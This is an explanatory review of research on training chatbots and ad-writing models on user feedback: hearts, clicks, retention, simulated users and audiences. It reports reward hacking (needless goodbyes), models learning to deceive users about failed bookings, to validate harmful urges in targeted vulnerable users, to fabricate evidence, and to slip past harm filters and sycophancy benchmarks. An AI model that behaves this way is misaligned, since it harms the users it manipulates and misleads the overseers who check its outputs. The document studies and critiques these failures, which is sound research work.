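Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would leave each predicted preference unchanged but shrink the 16% loss to about 2%. The gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is more informative. It corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline against the moderate version. By this measure, heart training made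 the chatbot less helpful, but not drastically.

### 280 more hearts per million replies

The 28% increase raised the share of replies that got a heart from 0.100% to 0.128%, or about one extra heart for every 3,600 replies. But training changed the model for everyone, including the great majority who never reacted. Its tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

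With at least a million prompts for each version, the aggressive version's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 187 to 374 extra hearts per million. The moderate version's gain of 97 is less certain, with an interval of 7 to 187. Both intervals treat every reply as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Meta counted hearts per reply, so a chatbot could raise that rate by ending conversations sooner. For example, if the average conversation shrank from ten replies to eight and users gave the same total number of hearts, the rate would rise by 25%. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a related problem in A/B tests of chatbots, in which a model improves its results by steering users towards prompts that it handles well. Random assignment doesn't prevent either effect, because both happen after the user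 starts interacting with the model. The heart-trained versions did learn to end conversations, but Meta's published figures don't show how much of the 28% came from shorter conversations.

### The goodbye hack

Han and colleagues found that the aggressive version had begun to say goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!", then did the same after each of the next two messages. In a sample comparison, the higher-scoring reply to a user's greeting is that it was nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

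Users often give hearts as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. In most of those cases the user had presumably decided to leave before the model replied, and that decision led to both the farewell and the heart. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the policy then produced farewells for people who weren't leaving.

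Choosing the best of four replies can amplify a rare habit quickly. If 0.72% of replies contain a goodbye, spread evenly over the prompts, the chance that at least one of four does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0072)^4 \approx 2.8\%$$

A reward model that always preferred the goodbye would therefore make it almost four times as common among the chosen replies in a single round. The match with the aggressive version's 2.8% is a coincidence, since training ran for about 10,000 steps and the reward model didn't always prefer the goodbye, but it shows how little selection was needed to make goodbyes that common.

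The reward also scored each reply on its own, so it did not account for effects on the rest of the conversation, such as a question leading to a better answer two turns later or a goodbye ending it too soon.

### Did a lower weight avoid the problem?

Han and colleagues defend their method by pointing to the moderate version, which earned more hearts, was only slightly less helpful, and showed no visible reward hacking. They recommend trying several weights and stopping before reward hacking appears.

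The researchers' own counts suggest that the moderate version did not fully avoid the hack. Its rate of "bye" nearly tripled, which was about 60% of the aggressive version's increase, while its gain in hearts was about 35% of the aggressive version's. Per million replies, the moderate version produced 12,800 more replies containing a goodbye and 97 more hearts. Some of those goodbyes may have been polite endings, and the endless farewells did disappear at the lower weight, which matters to users. But goodbyes were still more frequent, at a level that people reading individual replies did not recognise as a hack.

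The researchers noticed the hack by reading replies from the three versions. The usual metrics didn't identify it. Live and predicted hearts went up, reply length barely changed, and a sentiment classifier registered a more positive tone. The helpfulness score fell, but a lower average doesn't show that the model has started saying goodbye to people who have just arrived, and counting the word "bye" is easy only once someone knows to look for it. Han and colleagues concede that reading replies doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes, and that the problem is worse here because users, not researchers, define what the reward favours. They suggest counting the heart score only for replies that the helpfulness model already rates highly, but leave that for future work.

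### Rewarding longer chats and return visits

A developer worried about premature goodbyes could instead reward replies that keep the user talking. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, had tried this two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on logged conversations. Under their simplest rule, a reply was good if the user answered it and bad if the conversation stopped there. That rule would usually have marked a farewell as bad, even one that might have earned a heart at Meta.

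Chai did not update the chatbot's weights. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the reward model chose which one to send. In the best case, average conversation length rose by 70%. The company also ran a 30-day test that assigned new users to different reward models and compared them with users who had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
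|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

This is better evidence about retention than Meta's regression, because Chai changed the replies and then measured who came back. The reward that produced the longest chats produced the smallest gain in retention. People may keep talking to a chatbot that frustrates or provokes them but not come back later.

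An experiment with BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, supports that reading. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) also used reward models to choose among candidate replies. When they selected for replies that users would answer, 24.5% of the chosen messages were controversial, compared with 17% for the original chatbot, and 12.5% were unfriendly, compared with 9%. When they selected for replies that would get a joyful answer of at least five words, the figures fell to 8.5% and 6%. Crowdworkers preferred the replies selected for joyful answers to the original chatbot's, but did not prefer those selected for getting any answer.

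These companies want retention, so they could reward return visits directly. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, using Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, from expressing an insight to returning several days later, and used different combinations of the predictions to choose replies. Selecting only for return visits raised predicted retention by only 0.78 percentage points in simulated conversations. Whether somebody comes back next week depends so little on any one reply that the model's predictions hardly differed between candidates.

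Selecting only for the user's agreement did almost twice as well, at 1.47 points. It also made users write less, and they showed fewer signs of distress, apparently because they disclosed less rather than because they felt better. A developer tracking only retention and distress would have mistaken this for success. A weighted combination of 26 signals reached 1.54 points without suppressing signs of distress this way. The team trained a model on that combination and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 users, while a similar number used the old version. Seven-day retention rose by 2.6 percentage points. The team never tried the single-signal versions on real users because it considered them too risky for vulnerable people. The evidence for their faults therefore comes from simulation.

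### What Meta has said since

In March 2026, another Meta team was more sceptical of user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with public releases from July 2024 to April 2025. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes, and concluded that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

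One of their reasons is the goodbye problem again, since users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Users also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. Approval rates differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.

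For these characters, Meta still used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat to help rank candidate replies, and then trained the model to imitate the highest-ranked ones. This is a milder use of user feedback than making hearts a separate objective, because annotators' preferences supplied the main score. But it is similar enough to the best-of-four selection in the heart study that describing the signals as "not used for reinforcement learning" could mislead an inspector.

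Meta also used user behaviour to measure progress. It compared each new version with the previous one in a seven-day A/B test of engagement, and seven of the eight versions after the public launch did better. The exception was version 12. Before the test, a reward model trained on user traffic had rated its replies above the previous version's an unusually high 70.7% of the time, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to exploit its grader.

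Meta has since moved to a new family of models, Muse. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says that the model that powered Meta AI from July scored 49.2 on an internal test of sycophancy, down from 57.9 for its predecessor. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), the October announcement of the next models, covers agent abilities and safety training but does not mention user reactions. The lower score and the omission do not show whether Meta AI still learns from hearts, since a developer can reduce sycophancy by dropping such a reward or by adding another that counteracts it.

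## Simulated users and audiences: what a model learns when approval can be gamed

OpenAI and Meta trained on feedback from whichever users pressed a button. Researchers who simulate users can decide which ones are gullible, give the same user two different answers, and retrain the model with one factor changed. This lets them show what caused a behaviour, but the users are language models instead of people.

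An early experiment of this kind appeared in November 2024, five months before the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, and rewarded it for pleasing simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
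|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by drink, gambling or theft talks to a therapy chatbot | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and has a good time | To leave out the risks |
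| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

### A simulated thumbs-up

Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. (In the smoking-type conversations the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, because Llama was not realistic enough.) The reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability $p(k)$ that the user model gave to each rating $k$:

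$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\, p(k)$$

If the user model gave an 8 a probability of 0.7 and a 6 a probability of 0.3, the reward was 7.4. The best sixteenth of the conversations then counted as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, trained the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated model then talked to new simulated users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

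A simulated user's reward can be checked, unlike a real thumbs-up. Anyone with the user model and its instructions can also see how the same simulated user would have rated a blunter reply.

The original model behaved well in nearly all conversations, though it gave some bad advice in the smoking-type ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the share of replies to susceptible users that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful reached 100%. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

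The models learned these behaviors in conversations of only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not rise much further. An inspector therefore can't rule out learned manipulation just because a model was rewarded for single replies and looks more like a tool than an agent. Inspectors also need the log of tool calls to detect the booking assistant's lies, because the messages users see contain only a polite confirmation.

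### Targeting 2% of users

So far, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so the team divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users approved when the chatbot validated a harmful urge, while the others approved of sound advice. The model saw a short background note on each user, like those a chatbot's memory might hold. The notes on gameable users mentioned traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot.

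Some invented ratings show why this leads to targeting. Suppose that encouragement earns a 9 from gameable users and a 3 from everyone else, while sound advice earns a 4 and an 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the possible policies score as follows:

| Policy | Gameable users | Other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
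| Encouragement for gameable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The model can learn to treat the two groups differently because the background note is part of its prompt. Training makes encouraging replies more likely after notes that mention dependence on the chatbot, where they end up among the good examples, and less likely after other notes, where they end up among the bad ones. The model can learn this without a plan to find victims, as long as a detail in the prompt predicts which replies will be rated highly. A developer watching the average rating would see it rise slowly by a tenth of a point.

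When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model behaved harmfully towards them and appropriately towards the other 98%. A version trained with 10% gameable users advised one recovering addict, worried about staying awake at work, to take a small hit of methamphetamine. Harm to gameable users hardly depended on how rare they were. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the team argues that the effect probably depends on the number of such examples in the training data, not their share, just as a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris.

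The model can learn to pick out gameable users by an arbitrary detail. When the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use colour, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. Without notes, it used cues in the user's message. When the opening messages were identical too, it had to tell the two groups apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. In that case, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others.

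### Reading transcripts at random

Suppose an inspector reads $n$ conversations chosen at random, and 2% of all conversations involve gameable users. The chance that the sample contains none of them is $0.98^n$:

| Transcripts read | Chance of seeing no gameable user |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 150 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.2% |

An inspector needs 149 transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one from the group, or 2,995 if the group were 0.1% of users. One terrible reply in 149 could still pass for an ordinary mistake, because the pattern only shows when someone compares several such replies and notices what the users have in common. Typing gibberish was enough to make Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, say needless goodbyes, but here the inspector would need to know which user trait to mention.

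Access to the training data could shorten the search. The thumbs-up examples made up only 6.25% of the conversations. If they included every conversation with a gameable user, those conversations would form 32% of the set, and eight transcripts drawn from it would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one. This is the best case, because sound advice to other users can take some of the places in the set, but an inspector still has good reason to ask for the examples that training reinforced before asking for a random sample.

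### Two attempts at a fix

The team first tried adding ordinary safety data to each round of training. They used harmless and harmful replies from public datasets, either Anthropic's HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, labelled as good and bad examples. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little overall, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. General examples of polite refusals apparently do little to counter what a model has learned specifically about what dependent users like to hear.

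GPT-4o-mini also served as a judge, removing harmful conversations before training. Different versions of this filter used a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and another added the rejected conversations to the bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best, and filtering failed in two ways.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge identified most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned the harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the judge had passed. If a mildly indulgent reply consistently scores higher than a firm one, training can make the model more indulgent than any reply in the filtered data. The judge eventually rejected almost all of the therapy conversations, and the model was still harmful.

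In the booking setting, the judge stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model replied that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggested trying something shorter first. The judge could see the failed tool call and had been instructed that hiding such errors was deception, but it often missed this kind of deception. Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole, because the filter removes one way of earning approval but the model is still rewarded for finding another.

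### Standard tests missed most of it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores but hardly improved its behaviour towards gameable users, so a developer relying on the scores would have thought the fix had worked.

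The tests missed the behaviour because their prompts lacked the cue. In the comments under the blog post, a team member guessed that adding the gameable users' traits to every test prompt would make the scores much worse. An outside tester would first have to know those traits, which are easiest to find in the training data.

The model's written reasoning was not much more help. When the team had it reason before answering, the reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. It sometimes included an explicit plan to mislead the user, but a search for stated bad intentions would have missed most cases.

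General tests sometimes show a small effect. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on therapy conversations rated by simulated users, some of whom had biased views. The model scored 27.9% on a test of deception when no users were biased. When 10% were biased, it scored 30.5% or 31.1%, depending on the training method. Both scores were lower at 20% than at 10%, so the rise at 10% may be partly noise. When all users were biased, the scores were 36.5% and 32.2%.

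### Moloch's Bargain

Therapy users judge one reply at a time, but the audiences of advertisers and politicians choose between competing messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models, instructed to stay faithful to the source, wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social-media posts about real news articles.

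For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, explained what they thought and picked one. In the simpler method, training made the majority's choice more likely. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then set each trained model against its untrained self on 1,024 new items and used GPT-4o to check the messages for misconduct. With text feedback, the results were:

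| Task | Model | Share of choices won | Type of misconduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
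| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract gives more dramatic figures, but it mostly pairs results from different models. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from Llama models trained by different methods. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, and the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. Only the social-media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, describe a single model. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so 6.3% means the trained model won 56.3% of the choices.

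The evidence of misconduct is uneven too. Llama's 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two runs the rate was the same before and after training. Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much better supported, with similar results in every run. Llama became more accurate on the same task.

"Disinformation" here means adding a number that isn't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. Invented figures matter in news, but this definition covers slips as well as propaganda. For the campaign statements, El and Zou also counted populist phrases such as "take back". The share of Qwen's statements containing them rose from 27% to 30%.

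A repeat of the experiment used a different simulated audience. The original personas were short biographies, including those of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The new ones listed only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a town. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. The harmful behaviours a model learns therefore depend on the simulated audience, which makes it hard to predict what it would learn from a real one.

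Competition makes even modest effects more troubling. A seller has good reason to train its model if training lets it win 56% of choices against an untrained rival. If the rival trains the same way, each should win about 50% of choices, so neither seller has an advantage and buyers see more false claims. El and Zou call this a race to the bottom, although they tested trained models only against their untrained versions and against each other, not over repeated rounds of retraining.

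### Persuading a simulated juror

A follow-up by Wei, Desai and colleagues (October 2026), *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model had three turns to convince a simulated juror, and its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether the models invented evidence.

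With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, the smaller model raised the probability to about 59% before training and about 96% after 100 training steps. Its invented claims rose from roughly one per trial to more than six. One invented claim, in an 1804 murder case, was that nobody had reported a phantom on the night of the killing, which came after a rumour about a ghost had frightened Hammersmith for weeks. After training, the models also fabricated more in conversations about selling houses and nutrition, which they had not trained on.

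Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish these tactics from fabrication, so training could favour whatever worked and was easy to find. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked about them, which suggests that some of the falsehoods were mistakes rather than lies.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Explaining the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded during training. Models taught to spot fabrications did so with nearly perfect accuracy but used forbidden tactics about as often as before. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic worked better. It cut the number per trial by more than half, though it reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced false claims. The penalty also made the models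 less persuasive, and the shift in the juror's belief grew by only about 27% over training. The best compromise combined the penalty with written guidance and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model.

Agents can learn to mislead without being retrained. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and others in which bidding agents rewrote their own instructions, came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so.

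### Are simulated users too easy to fool?

The users in all these experiments are models, and real people may be harder to fool. A real buyer can look up what a phone case is made of, and El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented facts. Williams and colleagues concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as is a world in which harmful choices reliably make users happier. They also created the vulnerability themselves by telling some simulated users to reward validation. Their experiment shows what training does when such people exist, but not how common they are.

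They argue that a small minority is enough, and some real users almost certainly do reward a chatbot for endorsing a bad idea. El and Zou also tested their Llama sales model on people. In 925 comparisons, 38 participants preferred its descriptions to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as predicted from the simulation. The result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test assumes independent answers and each person gave about 24. The comparisons also measured only persuasion, and nobody checked whether it was due to false claims.

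Real users have since supplied some of the missing evidence. After training that included users' thumbs ratings, ChatGPT's April 2025 update validated doubts and impulsive decisions much as the therapy chatbot had, although OpenAI changed other things too. Training on heart reactions at Meta produced clear reward hacking, but the model learned to say goodbye. Neither company reported a model that singled out vulnerable people. That isn't strong evidence that neither model did so, since OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and Meta's published figures don't separate susceptible users from the rest.

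Real feedback is also much sparser than simulated feedback, which makes targeting harder to learn. The simulator rated every conversation, but only about one Meta AI reply in a thousand got a heart. At that rate, a group making up 2% of users would give about 20 hearts in a million logged replies and about 20,000 in a billion. If the number of examples matters more than their share, as Williams and colleagues argue, the risk of targeting is greatest for the largest services, especially those that give the model a memory of each user.

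Williams and colleagues point out that, when they wrote, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. This suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the training caused those replies. Advertisements that real people can click on are a better test of competition between sellers than simulated shoppers are, and Meta has trained a model on such clicks.

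## Facebook advertisements: training on clicks when the goal is purchases

Since November 2023, advertisers on Facebook have been able to enter the text of an advertisement and get back several rewritten versions. They decide whether to publish these suggestions, and can edit them or ask for more. One advertisement can run up to five texts, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best. The feature is called Text Generation, and its first model learned by imitating examples of good advertising copy. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model, AdLlama, which Meta trained to write text that people click on.

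### Seven million pairs

Clicks on an advertisement depend on the picture, the product and the audience as well as the wording. To isolate the effect of the wording, the team used records from an older Meta tool that lets advertisers try several texts of their own in one advertisement while the image, title and targeting stay the same. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each. It then paired texts from the same advertisement and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred, which produced about 7 million pairs.

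The team trained a reward model on these pairs using the Bradley–Terry method. They also tried predicting the click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts, which is what matters when the policy chooses between them.

This is better data than Meta's heart reactions because each pair compares two texts in the same setting. A view without a click also counts against a text, so the thousands of people who scroll past contribute to the reward. But the older tool did not assign viewers to texts at random. It automatically tests and optimises the versions, and it may show two texts to different kinds of people within the same target audience. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks to the text, which the design does not fully support.

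On pairs it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the text with more clicks per view about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the labels are wrong, which limits the score any model can reach. For example, if two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, the better text has the higher recorded rate only about 64% of the time after 2,000 views each, so even a perfect judge would score about 64% on such pairs.

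### The objective and its penalties

In the next stage, the policy wrote new versions of advertisers' texts and the reward model scored them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, adjusted the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) - \alpha\, \text{length}(y) \,\right]$$

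Here $x$ is the advertiser's text, $y$ is the new version and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, the only term that carries information about clicks. The KL penalty has weight $\beta$, and the reference model is presumably the imitation model that training started from. The last term subtracts $\alpha$ for every token, because the policy tended to write overly long texts.

Meta did not publish either weight. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, a version 20 tokens longer than another would need a score 0.2 higher to make up for its length, which means the reward model would have to give it about a 55% chance of getting more clicks per view.

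The penalties did not prevent reward hacking. PPO reliably raised the score, but after enough steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The team therefore saved versions of the model during training and chose among them using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements. A second reward model can expose texts that exploit an accidental flaw in the first, but not misleading texts that really do get clicks, since both reward models would correctly give those a high score.

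### Ten weeks on Facebook

Meta tested AdLlama from 16 February to 25 April 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 variations of their ad texts. Meta randomly gave roughly half of the advertisers AdLlama and the others an improved imitation model, trained on rewrites by a larger model and by human contractors.

Jiang and colleagues compared clicks per view across all the advertisements that each advertiser created to prompt an immediate action, including those that used no AI text. After adjusting for differences between advertisers, they found that AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% (p = 0.0296), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so the test gives good evidence of an improvement, but its size is uncertain. Without the adjustments, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference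 of 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), although the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also gave the delivery system more texts to choose from, so it could have found better ones even if the average suggestion was no better. The main result of 6.7% measures the effect of giving an advertiser the new tool, which is what Meta needed to know, but it may overstate how much more appealing the writing became.

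Both models started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023, so the size of the effect is now mostly of historical interest. A current model would write better ads before any training on clicks. It might therefore gain less from that training, or it might learn more from the same data.

### Why Meta did not train on purchases

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that click-through rate is usually a proxy for the true goal, the number of purchases per view. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is far noisier.

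Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one click in 50 leads to a purchase, and that text B is 10% better than text A at producing both:

| | Clicks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| True rate per view, A and B | 3% and 3.3% | 0.06% and 0.066% |
| Expected number in 2,000 views, A and B | 60 and 66 | 1.2 and 1.32 |
| Chance that B is ahead after 2,000 views | 69% | 39% |
| Chance that A is ahead | 28% | 34% |
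| Chance of a tie | 3% | 27% |
| Views of each text needed for a reliable test | 53,000 | 2.7 million |

The last row assumes a test that detects the difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two rates, the number of views needed for each text is approximately

$$n \approx 7.85\; \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_B - p_A)^2}$$

For a fixed percentage difference between small rates, $n$ is nearly proportional to $1/p_A$, so an event 50 times rarer needs about 50 times as many views. The test needs roughly 1,700 events per text whether it counts clicks or purchases, and purchases take much longer to accumulate.

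A reward model doesn't need a correct label for every pair, because errors in millions of labels partly cancel out. But in the example, if the developer discards ties, a label from clicks is right about 71% of the time and a label from purchases only about 54%. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the accuracy margin over 50%, so a developer would need something like 40 times as many pairs to learn as much from purchases, and Meta already had 7 million pairs.

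### What clicks leave out

Clicks are a good substitute as long as the people who click on one text are about as likely to buy as those who click on another:

$$\text{purchases per view} = \text{clicks per view} \times \text{purchases per click}$$

An ad's text can raise the share of viewers who click while lowering the share of clickers who buy. Suppose 3% of viewers click on a shoe shop's plain ad and 2% of those clickers buy something, which gives 60 purchases per 100,000 views. Another version promises shoes from $20, although only one pair is that cheap. It gets clicks from 4% of viewers, but only 1.2% of them buy, which gives 48 purchases. A reward model trained on clicks scores the second version higher, even though the shop makes 20% fewer sales with it and, if it pays by the click, spends more on advertising.

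Jiang and colleagues report clicks, views and the numbers of advertisements and variations, but not sales or costs. The extra clicks might therefore have brought in proportionately more purchases or hardly any, although they describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. Improving a proxy does not always increase purchases. *SHE* (2025) describes a search model for online shopping that improved relevance, according to human evaluators. When it first went live, orders and sales value fell slightly, because people were unlikely to buy some of the relevant products. After engineers changed earlier stages of the search system to account for likely purchases, orders were 1.26% higher in a four-day A/B test.

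AdLlama's objective also doesn't measure whether an ad is true. If the policy adds "free delivery" to an ad for a shop that charges for delivery, the false claim may well attract clicks. In El and Zou's sales simulation, models misrepresented products slightly more often after they were trained to win customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest creativity and adherence to an advertiser's instructions as topics for future work, but don't report measuring accuracy. They do note that the machine-written examples used to train the imitation model, AdLlama's starting point, had higher rates of hallucination (invented content) than the human-written ones.

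The main safeguard is the advertiser, who has to select a text before the public sees it. Advertisers know whether delivery is free and can delete a false claim that it is, but they may also overlook the claim or keep it because it works. The reward did not include their choices, although Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later version could weight the click-through rate by the likelihood that an advertiser would select the text.

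### Completed purchases as the reward

A developer with enough data can use purchases themselves. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, has a shopping assistant called Jingyan that discusses products with customers and searches the catalogue. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a model on 6,303 of its conversations that had ended in a purchase. Given the conversation, a profile of the customer and the search results, the model had to rank the products. If the product that the customer had bought came in position $k$ of the top ten, the reward was

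$$R = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

The model received a reward of 1 for ranking the purchased product first, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. It received 0 for a list without the product and −1 for a badly formatted answer. On 698 other conversations, the model ranked the purchased product first 41.1% of the time, up from 26.8%, and in the top ten 86% of the time, up from 61%.

The customers had already bought their products, so the model's answers couldn't change the signal. Anyone with the log can check the reward, and the model couldn't increase it by pressuring shoppers. But the reward measures how well the model predicts what a customer bought, not whether its advice leads to a sale, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on logs. Customers saw suggestions from Jingyan, the old assistant, while choosing, so the labels partly reflect its recommendations. Every conversation used for this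 reward ended in a purchase, so there were no examples where the best advice was to buy nothing. The reward also doesn't account for whether the customer later regretted the purchase and returned the product.

Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the model regularly from new logs. If JD.com did this while using the trained model, the model's rankings would begin to influence the purchases that determine its next rewards.

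Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, has used a reward based on conversions, the actions an advertiser wants, such as purchases, to train a model that writes advertising text. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model for the predicted share of views that lead to a click and then a conversion. Conversions are rarer than clicks, so they trained one network to predict both, so that the part shared by the two tasks could also learn from clicks.

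In a live A/B test, the model trained with reinforcement learning produced 9.19% more conversions per view than Baidu's old production model. A newer model trained only by imitation had already produced 5.25% more than the old one, so reinforcement learning seems to have added about 3.7%. Wang and colleagues call the gain statistically significant but give no sample size or confidence interval.

They also trained versions of the model with different combinations of rewards. "Semantic quality" in their results combines correctness, relevance to the advertiser's business, and avoidance of risky content such as exaggerated claims:

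| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per view | Semantic quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| The same, plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.211 |
| The same, plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.621 | 0.894 |
| The same, plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| The same, with some penalties applied to individual tokens | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.965 |

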